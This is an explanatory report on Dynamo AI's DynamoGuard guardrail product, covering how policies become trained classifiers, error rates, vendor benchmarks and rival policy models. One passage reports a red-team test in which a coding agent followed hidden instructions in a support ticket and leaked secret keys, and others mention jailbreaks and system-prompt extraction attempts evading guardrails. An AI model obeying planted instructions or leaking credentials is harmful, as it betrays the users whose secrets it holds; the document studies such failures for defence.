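# DynamoGuard: Dynamo AI's guardrails written in plain language

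## What DynamoGuard is and how it checks a conversation

DynamoGuard is commercial software that checks the messages people send to a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and the model's answers. Each automatic check, called a guardrail, enforces one policy, which is a written rule such as "do not give financial advice". A guardrail can flag or block text that breaks its rule. Companies that buy DynamoGuard can use ready-made policies or write their own in ordinary language, and the software trains a small model to enforce each policy they write.

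Language models already come with safety training from their developers. But in *DynamoGuard*, the post that launched the product, Lin (2024) argued that this training rests on a few broad principles, while most of the violations that worry a company are edge cases of its own rules. For example, a model developer would not think to train a chatbot against recommending a pension fund, but the recommendation may be a compliance problem for a bank that runs the chatbot.

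### The company and its other products

Vaikkunth Mugunthan and Christian Lau founded Dynamo AI, the San Francisco company that makes DynamoGuard, in 2021, according to Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator they went through. Both earned doctorates at MIT in 2022, according to MIT News. The company was first called DynamoFL, and its first product was a tool for federated learning, which trains a model by sending it to where the data is stored instead of collecting the data in one place. The idea came from the last chapter of Mugunthan's thesis, according to *Dynamo AI* (2024), a case study from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Customers had other worries about AI, including new laws and misuse by users, and the company expanded into compliance and security in late 2023 and early 2024.

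DynamoGuard launched on January 10, 2024, during that change. In April, *DynamoFL Evolves to Dynamo AI* (Mugunthan, 2024) announced the new company name and presented a suite of three products: DynamoEval for testing a system before release, DynamoEnhance for fixing the faults those tests found, and DynamoGuard for monitoring the system once people were using it. The company's current documentation, *Getting Started with DynamoAI*, lists DynamoEval, DynamoGuard and AgentWarden, but not DynamoEnhance. Dynamo AI's newest page for financial firms uses no product names for these and offers three groups of capabilities: evaluation, real-time controls and agent security. DynamoGuard corresponds to the real-time controls.

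AgentWarden deals with agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a code repository or an email account. When it launched in November 2025, it offered only a risk assessment. *Introducing the First of Dynamo AgentWarden’s Capabilities for Agentic AI Security* (Lin, 2025) describes an attack by the company's own team in which a coding agent opened a customer's support ticket containing hidden instructions and then leaked secret keys. The agent did the damage through its tools, so a product that inspects only the chat between a user and a model could easily miss it. AgentWarden now also intervenes while an agent is running. According to Dynamo AI, it can allow a tool call, deny it, or hold it for a person's approval. AgentWarden partly overlaps with DynamoGuard, because Dynamo AI lists prompts and final responses among the things AgentWarden evaluates, alongside tools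 and their outputs.

### The path of a message

Suppose a bank has a policy against giving investment advice, and a customer asks its website's chatbot whether to move their savings into gold. Normally the bank's application would send that question straight to the model's endpoint, the network address software uses to call the model. According to Dynamo AI's product page, *Catch AI Misuse and Failures in Real Time*, the bank's developers install DynamoGuard by replacing that address with DynamoGuard's own chat endpoint. The application then calls DynamoGuard, which calls the model. Dynamo AI calls this a "wrapper" in its documentation. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works with closed commercial models as well as open ones.

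The customer's question goes first to the input guardrails. Each one uses a guardrail model, a small model that only labels text as compliant or non-compliant with a policy. If the label is non-compliant and the policy's action is to block, the main model never receives the question. Otherwise the main model writes its answer, and the output guardrails check that answer before the customer gets it.

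Each policy applies either to user inputs or to model responses. An input guardrail strict enough to stop the question about gold will also stop customers who would have been content with a neutral explanation of how the bank's savings accounts work. An output guardrail lets the question through and catches only an answer that strays into advice, but the main model has to run first. An output guardrail also needs to see the question, because an answer like "Yes, all of it" is harmless or not depending on what was asked. *How to Evaluate Guardrails*, the evaluation chapter of Dynamo AI's public 2025 Playbook, therefore recommends different test data for each type. A test case for an input guardrail is a message and its correct label, while a test case for an output guardrail includes both the prompt and the response. If the model answers from documents that the application has looked up, the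 test case also includes the retrieved passages.

DynamoGuard can handle a non-compliant text in several ways. Dynamo AI's documentation lists detecting, sanitizing or blocking it, while a newer list from the company has block, redact, sanitize, warn or route. Redacting and sanitizing change the problematic part and let the rest through, which suits a message that is fine apart from an account number. Routing can send a sensitive case to a human reviewer. A company can also only flag violations and track them on a monitoring dashboard, which is a cautious way to start with a policy whose error rate nobody knows yet.

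Alternatively, an application can keep calling its own model and send texts separately to Dynamo AI's analyze endpoint, which also accepts text as a stream. The application's developers then have to act on the result themselves.

LiteLLM's manual page *DynamoAI Guardrails* shows what a developer sees when a request is blocked. LiteLLM is another company's gateway, software through which an application can reach models from many providers. A harmless request returns the usual success code, HTTP 200, with the model's answer. A blocked request returns HTTP 500 and an error message that gives the number of violations and, for each, the policy's name and ID, the action, the method (for instance toxicity) and a description. HTTP 500 is the general code for a fault inside a server, so a developer who does not parse the message will have trouble telling a blocked request from a crash, and the customer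 may see a generic error instead of a polite refusal.

Developers choose when the check runs. In `pre_call` mode, it runs on the input before the model receives it, and in `post_call` mode, it runs on the output. In `during_call` mode, it runs on the input while the model is working on it. This reduces waiting time, but the model already has the text when the guardrail intervenes, so the mode is a poor choice for keeping personal data from an outside provider. For every check, LiteLLM logs Dynamo AI's full response, the start and end times, and the status as success, intervention, or failure to respond.

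The LiteLLM integration enforces only the block action, which a buyer could miss. LiteLLM treats warn, redact and sanitize as successes and passes the text on. A bank that set its personal-data policy to redact and used DynamoGuard through LiteLLM would still send account numbers to the model. The gap is in LiteLLM's connector and need not exist when an application calls DynamoGuard directly.

### Kinds of policy and places to run them

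The documentation lists four kinds of policy: personal data, hallucination, toxicity and custom content. Hallucination policies check for statements the model has made up, toxicity policies cover more than 15 categories of content, and customers write the custom content policies. The product page adds simple keyword detection and a policy for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to slip instructions into a model's input or to bypass its restrictions. Dynamo AI now says it has over 150 ready-made guardrails in total.

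Companies with confidential data often cannot send it to another vendor's servers, and much of Dynamo AI's sales material is about where the checks can run. A customer can install DynamoGuard in its own private section of a public cloud or on its own physical servers, and Dynamo AI advertises that it can run on ordinary processors without graphics chips. Dynamo AI also offers government buyers versions for air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. A browser extension for Chrome and Firefox covers employees who use Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT on the web, where the employer has no application of its own to put a wrapper around.

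The guardrails can also run on the user's own laptop or phone. *Introducing DynamoGuard On-Device Guardrails* (Fozdar, 2025) announced this version in June 2025 for two kinds of deployment. In a hybrid deployment, the device checks a prompt before sending it to a cloud service. In a fully local deployment, the language model also runs on the device, and nothing leaves it. The guardrail models are small language models that the company has shrunk further by quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision.

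Fozdar reports a latency of less than 55 milliseconds, power consumption of under 1% (presumably of the battery) for up to 1,000 guardrail requests, and more than 100 different guardrails on a single device. A hundred separate models would quickly fill a laptop's memory. The post attributes the memory saving to a "multiplexing" algorithm and a model trained for the purpose, without explaining either. If the latency figure holds, a user would hardly notice the delay, but Fozdar does not name the device, give the length of the texts, or say whether 55 milliseconds covers one guardrail or all hundred. The post also gives no accuracy figure for the on-device models, which matters because quantization can reduce accuracy. These are a vendor's numbers for a favorable case, and a buyer would want to repeat the measurements on its own machines.

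### Counting the errors

Dynamo AI warns in its documentation that it "cannot guarantee 100% accurate detection of noncompliant events" and tells users to tune their guardrails. No classifier can guarantee perfect accuracy. A buyer needs to know how often a guardrail errs and in which direction, and four measures are commonly used for this.

- Recall is the share of non-compliant texts that the guardrail catches.
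- The false positive rate is the share of compliant texts that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are non-compliant.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high.

High recall alone is weak evidence that a guardrail works well, because a guardrail that flags everything has perfect recall. Dynamo AI makes this point in the Playbook and also warns that security teams tend to pursue recall until the guardrails get in the way of ordinary users.

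A guardrail can have high recall and a low false positive rate but still have low precision. The rates in this example are illustrative, not DynamoGuard's. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 break the policy. A guardrail with 95% recall catches 95 of them and misses 5. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages. Only 95 of the 590 flagged messages are real violations, so its precision is about 16%. A reviewer would have to open about six flagged messages, on average, to find one real violation.

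The next table varies one number at a time and keeps recall at 95%.

| Violations among 10,000 messages | False positive rate | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% | 0.65 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 0.95 |

The guardrail is equally good in the first and last rows, and only the mix of messages differs. Test sets often contain about as many violations as harmless texts, but real traffic usually does not, so precision or F1 from a balanced test is a poor guide to the workload a bank's reviewers will face. Recall and the false positive rate apply better to real traffic, provided the test messages resemble the real ones.

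A guardrail model typically produces a score, and a threshold turns that score into a label. A company can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more violations but raises more false alarms. The usual way to show this tradeoff is a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number for comparing models.

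False alarms also add up across guardrails, or "stack", as Dynamo AI puts it. If 12 guardrails each have a false positive rate of 5% and err independently, about 46% of harmless messages (1 − 0.95^12) will trip at least one. Real guardrails probably do not err independently, since an oddly worded message may set off several at once, and this overlap lowers the share of harmless messages flagged. Under the same assumption of independence, a hundred guardrails at 5% would flag more than 99% of harmless messages, so the ability to run a hundred on a device is useful only if each one almost never raises a false alarm.

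To keep the combined false positive rate of 12 independent guardrails at 5%, each one would need a rate of about 0.4%. The Playbook recommends setting a tolerable rate for the whole system as well as for each guardrail. But the same chapter recommends a minimum of 100 test examples per benchmark, and even if all 100 were harmless, a single false positive would produce a measured rate of 1%. A company that wants to run a dozen guardrails at once needs test sets many times larger to tell whether the false positive rate is low enough for its customers to tolerate.

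## How a written policy becomes a trained guardrail model

The rule "Block user requests for financial advice" is clear enough to classify many messages, but not all. Fozdar (2024), in *AI Content Moderation*, gives two easy cases. A customer who asks which mutual funds to choose for a retirement portfolio wants financial advice, and a customer who has forgotten a banking password does not. It is harder to classify a question about the advantages of keeping money in a savings account instead of a checking account, or about whether it is wise to refinance a mortgage when the Federal Reserve raises interest rates.

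The rule doesn't settle either question, because it doesn't define "finance" or "advice". Personal banking, real estate and economics may or may not count as finance, and asking for pros and cons may or may not count as asking for advice. Two compliance officers at the same bank could easily disagree about the savings account. A model trained on the rule alone would still label the question one way or the other, depending on which examples it happened to see.

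### Narrowing the definition

Dynamo AI uses its own models to look for ambiguities in a draft policy, which the policy's author then resolves. In a policy on financial advice, for example, the author clarifies "finance" by listing topics (the company's ready-made financial-advice guardrail has 18) and "advice" by listing kinds of request, from asking for a definition to asking for a personal recommendation. The author can then decide which kinds of request to allow on which topics.

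Fozdar recommends making these decisions by risk. A chatbot that answers a factual question, such as what a bond is, is unlikely to break a law or hurt anyone. Personalized advice about a loan is riskier, because many laws apply to lending and a wrong answer can damage someone's finances. A chatbot for the public also usually carries more risk than one for employees, so a bank might reasonably start from the same opening sentence and write a different policy for each.

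Fozdar's final version of the rule still blocks requests for financial advice but defines what counts as advice. It disallows requests for best practices, general advice or personalized advice on topics such as investing, corporate finance, lending and real estate. It allows requests for explanations of financial concepts and products, factual information and customer support.

Under this wording, the refinancing question is a request for general advice about lending, so the guardrail should block it. The savings question is probably a request to explain two products, so the guardrail should allow it. But the list of disallowed topics ends in "etc.", and a strict reader could take that to include consumer banking and treat "what are the advantages" as a request for general advice. A bank that cares about this question should name consumer banking in the policy and specify which requests about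 it are acceptable.

Writing a good policy is slow work with any vendor's product. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a paper on drafting moderation policies automatically, lists domain expertise, repeated iteration and frequent updates among the things a good policy requires.

### Writing the policy in DynamoGuard

The fullest account of the next steps is in the Playbook, which Dynamo AI released in March 2025. In *The AI Playbook You've Been Waiting For*, Ross (2025) announced it as the first of a series and said it would cover how to create, evaluate and monitor guardrails. Its opening chapter, Dynamo AI's *Overview*, says the Playbook is for technical and non-technical readers and does not map guardrails to the regulations of particular markets. The Playbook is partly sales material. Its chapter on creation, Dynamo AI's *How to Create Policy Guardrails*, warns that building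 guardrails in-house is costly and recommends platforms like the company's own. Most of its advice on wording would also apply to other products.

A user writing a custom policy first chooses between two subtypes, behavioral and data classification. The rule on financial advice is behavioral because it concerns what the customer is asking for, not the kind of data in the message.

The author also chooses whether the policy applies to inputs or outputs. The wording has to match that choice, since customers mostly ask questions and the model mostly makes statements. For example, an input policy disallows *asking* which fund to buy, and an output policy disallows *recommending* one. A bank that wants both needs two policies and two trained models. According to Dynamo AI's *Requirements* page, one graphics processor (GPU) can run ten times as many input guardrails as output guardrails, and only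 input guardrails can run on ordinary processors.

Then the author fills in the policy itself. For the bank's chatbot, an input policy based on Fozdar's wording and the Playbook's advice might look like this.

| Part of the policy | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Names the rule | Prohibit requests for financial advice |
| Description | States the rule and defines its key terms | Advice means a recommendation, general or personal, about what to do with money |
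| Use case | Describes the application and its domain | Customer support chatbot of a retail bank |
| Disallowed behaviors | Break the rule into specific violations | Investment advice: asking which funds or shares to buy |
| Allowed behaviors | Describe normal use and the near side of the line | Product information: asking how a savings account works |

Dynamo AI recommends five to ten behaviors in each list. DynamoGuard can suggest behaviors based on the description and use case, so the author can quickly see how a model interprets the draft.

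Policy writers can easily neglect the allowed list because they are thinking about violations, but the guardrail model has to learn what ordinary compliant messages look like in the application. It also needs examples close to the boundary between allowed and prohibited messages. In the Playbook's tax advice example, a chatbot may state the date when taxes are due but may not advise a person to file by a certain date.

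### The first round of labels

DynamoGuard now generates a small set of borderline examples from the policy. The person who wrote the policy labels each one compliant or non-compliant. The software requires equal numbers of the two labels.

Dynamo AI tells reviewers to label examples by the policy "as written, not as they wish it". A reviewer should be able to point to a disallowed behavior for each example marked non-compliant and an allowed behavior for each one marked compliant. If neither the allowed nor the disallowed behaviors cover an example, the reviewer should edit the policy.

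Suppose the savings question comes up in this round. The policy allows explanations of products, but the reviewer marks the question non-compliant because they have seen complaints about this kind of conversation. The guardrail model will learn from that label and may block the question even though the written policy permits it. An auditor who reads only the policy will then misunderstand what the bank enforces.

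The test helps catch omissions in the policy, but the same person writes the policy and applies the test. An author who never thought about insurance while writing is unlikely to notice the gap while labeling. Dynamo AI's *How to Monitor Guardrails* notes that several reviewers can make labels more reliable. A second reviewer would make sense here too, before the model is trained.

### A thousand synthetic examples

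After this review, DynamoGuard generates the full training set of around 1,000 examples. These are synthetic data, meaning that a model writes them and nobody collects them from real users. They fall into several categories:

- **In-domain examples** are ordinary messages for the application, such as a question about a mutual fund or a lost card. They should cover every part of the policy.
- **Borderline examples** are close to the line on either side, like the savings question.
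- **Diverse examples** vary the subject and phrasing so that the model can cope with messages unlike the ones its author had in mind.
- **Adversarial examples** imitate people who are trying to get a forbidden request past the guardrail.

Dynamo AI's descriptions of these categories have changed a little. In December 2024, Fozdar also listed "grounded" examples, which draw on data the customer uploads, and used "diverse" to mean edge cases. Two months later, *Inside Foundation Guardrails* (Ahlawat, 2025) listed borderline cases separately, split the adversarial group in two and left out the grounded examples. This may be because Ahlawat was describing the company's ready-made guardrails, which have no single customer whose data they could use. Dynamo AI's own compliance and product staff review the generated data for these guardrails and give feedback to the generation system.

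A thousand examples can be spread thinly across a broad policy. Fozdar's final wording distinguishes six kinds of request, three disallowed and three allowed. With 18 topics, there are 108 combinations, or about nine examples for each, before any of the thousand are used for adversarial messages or varied phrasing. A small model that already understands English can learn a good deal from nine examples, but a narrower policy would leave more for each combination. Dynamo AI says that granular guardrails may perform better than broad ones, though each additional guardrail adds delay and running costs.

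The customer can change any label before training starts, and Dynamo AI recommends reviewing as many examples as possible. If the corrections follow a pattern, such as a topic the generator repeatedly mislabels, the policy itself may need editing. If the bank's reviewer checks only 200 of the thousand examples, the other 800 keep the labels the generator gave them.

The older, shorter account in Dynamo AI's *Overview* of DynamoGuard mentions only one review, in which a team checks generated edge cases before training. The Playbook's second review, which covers the full training set, is an improvement because the model trains directly on any mistakes in that set.

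Next, fine-tuning trains an existing model further on the labeled examples until it can sort new messages the same way. This needs one GPU, according to Dynamo AI's hardware requirements. A customer without one can train the guardrail on Dynamo AI's servers and import the finished model. The bank then tests the guardrail and deploys it.

The Playbook's planning example allows four weeks for a set of five guardrails. Dynamo AI advertises on its product page that customers can create and deploy custom guardrails "in minutes", which may be true of the computing.

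### The generator and the undisclosed parts

The customer supplies the "utility LLM", Dynamo AI's name for the language model that writes the synthetic data. It can be an outside service such as OpenAI's or Mistral's, or a model on the customer's own servers, but it must be at least about as capable as Llama 8B, a small open model from Meta. The OpenAI models listed on the *Requirements* page, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are several generations old.

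Where the training data is generated affects the quality of the guardrail, so two customers with the same written policy could end up with noticeably different guardrails. Dynamo AI warns that generating the data on a single customer-owned GPU gives lower quality, and specifies four large GPUs for the best results. A bank that won't send its policies to an outside provider therefore has to buy more hardware or train its guardrail on worse examples.

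Dynamo AI directs the generator with a method it calls Automatic Policy Optimization, which its documentation describes only as "a proprietary technique" for generating edge cases from a natural-language policy. The company does not explain how the technique finds edge cases, how it assigns the first labels, or whether it filters out duplicates and mistakes. It is also unclear what the technique optimizes, since the description mentions generating examples but not improving the policy.

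Dynamo AI also hasn't said which models it fine-tunes. In an early post, *Meet DynamoGuard*, the company presented its own multilingual model, Dynamo 8B, which it hoped would support guardrails in many languages. Another post, *DynamoGuard 10x faster and more performant content moderation*, describes how the company shrinks its guardrail models through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a network.

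The hardware requirements suggest roughly how large the guardrail models are. A GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory can run 20 input guardrails or two output guardrails. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, so two would fit but 20 would not. Output guardrails could well be about that size, while input guardrails must either be much smaller or share most of their parameters. These are only inferences from memory sizes, and a bank that has to document its models would need to ask Dynamo AI for the actual details.

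A more general problem with relying on generated data is that the human reviewer may never see an example of something the language models all overlook. Language models look for ambiguities in the draft, suggest behaviors, write the borderline cases and the training set, and give the training set its first labels. Suppose the utility LLM writes questions like "Would it be advisable to invest in an index fund?" and the bank's real customers write "should i just dump it all in an index fund lol". The reviewer can approve every label in the training set and still get a guardrail that was never trained on a message like the second one.

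Testing won't reveal this if the test messages come from the same generator. Dynamo AI permits synthetic test data but says people should always check its labels and make sure its style matches real use. It also suggests labeling real usage data if a company has any. For the financial-advice policy, a few hundred real customer messages would be a much better test than a larger set of generated ones.

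### Correcting a guardrail after deployment

Once the guardrail is running, DynamoGuard logs each message with the label it received. Reviewers mark the labels they disagree with, and the person responsible for the policy decides which corrections to accept. The software then retrains the model on those corrections.

Reviewers also have to check messages that the guardrail did not flag, or they will find only its false alarms. Dynamo AI recommends a random sample, or one that represents all the important groups of users and kinds of message. To find previously unnoticed kinds of violation, it suggests looking first at messages where the guardrail's confidence was low. That would miss errors the guardrail made with high confidence, so the random sample is still necessary.

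A wrong label can have two quite different causes, and the Playbook illustrates them with the financial-advice policy. In one example, the guardrail lets through messages about insurance advice. The policy has no behavior that mentions insurance, so the fault is in the policy. The bank should add the behavior, generate new data and retrain. In the other example, the guardrail lets through requests for advice in an informal tone. The policy already forbids those requests and the model has misread them. The bank should leave the policy alone, add informal examples to the training data and retrain. (Readers who consult the Playbook should be careful with its names for these errors, "Type 1" and "Type 2", because it swaps them partway through the explanation.)

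When the guardrail misses a message, reviewers can apply the same test they used on the first round of labels. If they can point to a disallowed behavior that covers the message, the model made an error. If they can't, the policy has a gap, and the guardrail's label was, strictly speaking, correct.

Without this diagnosis, the bank might only relabel the insurance messages, which is quicker than editing the policy. The guardrail may well then start to block those messages, but the written policy still wouldn't cover insurance, so the gap could come back the next time someone generates training data from it.

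*DynamoGuard's Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF) Guardrail Improvement* (Fozdar, 2025) describes how the feedback loop worked for customers in finance with a policy against personalized financial advice. At first, the six guardrail models blocked some legitimate requests for general information, including questions about the company's security protections for consumers. They also let through gibberish and attempts to make the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. The customers uploaded more than 300 corrections, and later at least 250 more.

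Fozdar gives F1 and the false positive rate at each stage, but not recall. The last two columns show recall calculated from those two figures for two assumed shares of violations in the test samples, treating the six guardrails as one system.

| Stage | F1 | False positive rate | Recall if 50% are violations | Recall if 10% are violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 81% | 4.04% | 71% | 93% |
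| After the first round | 84% | 1.95% | 74% | 85% |
| After the second round | 92.5% | 1.50% | 87% | 98% |

False alarms fell by more than half, a gain for only a few hundred corrections. The change in missed violations is less clear because it depends on what share of the samples were violations. If half were, the guardrails caught more violations after each round. With a share of one tenth, they missed about twice as many after the first round as before it, then fewer than they originally had after the second. Fozdar also doesn't give the number of test samples or say whether they were separate from the corrections. If they overlapped, part of the improvement would come from memorizing the corrections.

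The missed gibberish is also odd because gibberish is not a request for financial advice. Neither is an attempt to read the system prompt. Some of the six guardrails may have enforced other policies that covered such messages. If not, the customers were labeling messages by what they wished the policy said, and the retraining taught the guardrails to follow those labels.

The feature's name is also a little misleading. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually means training a model to earn a high score based on people's preferences among its answers. Fozdar describes people correcting labels and the software retraining on the corrected examples, which sounds like ordinary fine-tuning.

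The model also needs retraining when the bank changes its policy, even if the guardrail works perfectly. If the bank gets permission to advise customers on savings accounts, for example, someone has to edit the behaviors, generate and review new data, retrain the model and test it again. The old rule stays in force until the new model is ready. Old corrections also need review, because a label that was right under the previous policy may now be wrong. A run-time policy model, such as the similarly named but separate *DynaGuard* (2025), avoids the retraining because it reads the written policy along with each message.

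## Accuracy, speed and cost beside other guardrails

Dynamo AI compared DynamoGuard with rival products in May 2024, a few months after the launch. It used 500 prompts, balanced between safe and unsafe, which people had labeled by blind majority vote. About 300 came from WildChat, the Allen Institute for AI's collection of real chatbot conversations, and others came from AdvBench, a prompt set used in jailbreak research. The rivals included moderation services from OpenAI and Microsoft, and Meta's open guardrail model, Llama Guard 2.

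Lin built a new test set because the labels in existing ones are unreliable. OpenAI's evaluation set labels an incitement to mass murder as safe, although OpenAI's definitions of hate and violence cover it. Fozdar had complained that same week that rival products scored over 80% on a standard benchmark but missed up to 58% of the toxic prompts in Dynamo AI's set. Lin's complaint about labels is fair, but Dynamo AI chose the prompts on which it then beat its competitors.

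No single model in Lin's paper was both ten times faster and more accurate, although the title claims both. The full model had the best F1, 90.36 out of 100, 2.33 points above Llama Guard 2. It took 0.26 seconds on compliant prompts and presumably longer on non-compliant ones, because it also writes out its reasons for those. The tenfold speedup came from a separate classifier, which answered in 0.0074 seconds on average but gives no reasons. Its F1 was 82.79, more than five points below Llama Guard 2.

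Lin nevertheless writes that the fast classifier "still beats all other providers in accuracy". Accuracy is the share of all prompts that a model labels correctly, so a model can sometimes have the lower F1 and the higher accuracy. That is impossible here if exactly half of the prompts were unsafe and Lin computed F1 for the unsafe class. Under those assumptions, with F1 and recall as fractions,

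accuracy = 1 − recall × (1/F1 − 1).

For a given F1, accuracy is highest when a model raises no false alarms and lowest when it catches every violation. The fast classifier's accuracy was therefore at most 85.3%, while Llama Guard 2, with an F1 of 88.03, scored at least 86.4%. The claim could still be true if the set was only roughly balanced, if F1 was an average over both classes, or if "providers" excludes Meta's free model.

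The full model's lead is also small. If each model's errors were split evenly between misses and false alarms, DynamoGuard made about 48 errors and Llama Guard 2 about 60. Another sample of 500 prompts could plausibly have erased that difference. Meta has since released newer versions of Llama Guard, so the comparison is out of date. The test also measured general harm, so it doesn't show a bank how well DynamoGuard enforces a rule about financial advice.

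### Ready-made guardrails

Dynamo AI's later figures are for Foundation Guardrails, its ready-made policies and models. According to Ahlawat, staff study the relevant regulations and break them into allowed and disallowed behaviors, then generate training data much as they would for a custom policy. They test the trained model with manual attacks and with automated ones that use altered wording and simulated jailbreaks. They release it only if its false positive rate is below 10% and its F1 is at least "0.9%", evidently a misprint for 0.9. Customers can then use the guardrail as it is or change both the policy and the test data.

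In February 2025, these guardrails had an average F1 of 0.94 and false positive rates under 10% on datasets that Dynamo AI curated itself. The average is high partly because guardrails that score below 0.9 aren't released and so aren't counted. If the team keeps improving a guardrail until it passes the same benchmark, it will probably score lower on new messages.

A small test also leaves the false positive rate uncertain. Suppose a company tests a guardrail on the Playbook's minimum of 100 examples, with 50 violations and 50 harmless messages. If the guardrail catches 47 violations and wrongly flags 3 harmless messages, its F1 is 0.94 and its measured false positive rate is 6%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 16%, so the true rate could still be above 10%. With 1,000 harmless messages and the same measured rate, the interval would narrow to about 5% to 8%.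 Dynamo AI says its internal datasets have more than 100 examples but doesn't say how many more.

Even an actual false positive rate of 10% would be too high for a bank that runs twelve guardrails at once. If their errors were independent, the guardrails would together flag 72% of harmless messages.

### Dynamo AI's test on financial and tax advice

Dynamo AI's researchers have also published a test closer to the product's intended use. In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers of roughly one gigabyte on synthetic data and tested them on four policies. A compliance officer and other annotators labeled the test messages by hand. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

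| Model | Unsafe topics | Financial advice | Tax advice | Prompt injection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per policy | 87.70 | 86.15 | 82.50 | 88.30 | 86.16 |
| One model for several policies | 91.07 | 90.81 | 85.00 | 87.30 | 88.54 |
| Merger of both kinds | 91.83 | 91.49 | 86.14 | 88.62 | 89.52 |
| GPT-4o | 87.07 | 80.07 | 83.67 | 85.34 | 84.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.00 | 67.33 | 75.34 | 53.37 | 69.01 |
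| Azure Content Safety | 45.04 | 15.20 | 41.80 | 46.96 | 37.25 |

(The paper prints an average of 87.34 for one model per policy, but the four scores average 86.16.)

Small trained models clearly beat GPT-4o on financial advice, but on tax advice GPT-4o did slightly better than the model trained for that policy alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might do better. Azure's low score on financial advice is unsurprising, because Microsoft built the service to detect content such as hate and violence.

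DynamoGuard's documented design gives each policy its own model, but in the second row a shared model did better on average. The shared model was first trained on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, and it reads a short description of the policy with each message. It then needed fewer than 1,000 examples of a new policy, while the separate models used up to 5,000. O'Neill and colleagues found that it did nearly as well with no further training. They present these as research models and do not say whether DynamoGuard uses them, although models of this size would fit the product's memory requirements for input guardrails.

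Their speed claim needs more caution. They describe their classifiers as 14 times faster than GPT-4, but their results list 0.018 seconds for GPT-4 and 0.013 to 0.022 seconds for the classifiers. They also sent prompts to the GPT models in batches, so the GPT times don't show how long a single customer would wait.

No independent test of DynamoGuard appears to have been published. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, compared nine other guardrails. The services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had F1 scores above 80%. Two other products flagged every prompt, and one flagged none. Wavestone left every product on its default settings, which is a sensible way to compare general filters but would reveal little about DynamoGuard, whose selling point is that customers write their own policies.

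### Training on a policy or reading it

A guardrail with fixed harm categories works immediately, but only for the harms its developer foresaw. DynamoGuard can enforce a bank's own rule, but only after training on it. A model that reads the policy at run time can enforce the rule as soon as someone writes it.

Some products fall in between. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, for instance, lets customers define a "denied topic" with a short description and a few sample phrases. Llama Guard also accepts custom categories, but it doesn't adapt to them well. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample of posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

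OpenAI released a run-time policy model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. It comes in two sizes under a permissive license and reasons about the developer's policy before it labels a text, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Customers run it on their own hardware, and the larger version fits on a single high-end data-center GPU. OpenAI concedes in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can do better, and that its model can be slow and expensive to run. The first point supports training in general, but DynamoGuard trains on only about a thousand examples.

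Researchers at the University of Maryland and Capital One trained DynaGuard, which is unrelated to DynamoGuard, on 40,000 dialogues with custom policies and 40,000 general safety examples. Their test set has 543 new dialogues, with a median of ten rules per policy and no rules from the training set. *DynaGuard* reports an F1 of 73.1 for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3. In a faster mode, without written reasoning, the model reached 72.5. A model can evidently learn to apply rules it has never seen, though with an F1 of 73 it still makes many errors.

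*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about which design is better. Mazza and Levi work at the company Plurai and presented the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their method broadly resembles DynamoGuard's. A language model writes 1,000 synthetic examples for one policy, and a smaller model trains on them. To check each label, one AI agent defends it to two AI judges, and both judges have to agree. The table gives accuracy on the paper's human-made test sets.

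| Model | Repeated messages | Employee privacy | Research plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained per policy | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 14B, trained per policy | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3B, trained per policy | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
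| GPT-5-mini | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Training made a large difference to GPT-4.1-nano, but the case for very small models is weaker. The 3B model only tied with gpt-oss-safeguard on research plans and trailed GPT-5-mini on three of the four tasks. The test sets have 112 to 200 examples each, so its lead over gpt-oss-safeguard on privacy is only three or four dialogues.

The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The DynaGuard team did not compare its model with models trained for each test policy, and Mazza and Levi did not test DynaGuard, although they borrowed two of its rules. Each of Mazza and Levi's tasks concerned a narrow question, whereas DynaGuard had to apply about ten rules at once. Training a model may well be the better choice for one stable rule, and using a model that reads the policy may well be better for a long list of rules that changes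 often. Neither team tested DynamoGuard.

Mazza and Levi also found that checking labels was essential. Without the debate, accuracy on one human-made test set fell from 0.85 to 0.58. When a single model criticized and revised its own examples instead, accuracy was 0.53. Dynamo AI's researchers similarly asked the generator to reflect on its own labels. DynamoGuard adds human review, which seems more important given this result.

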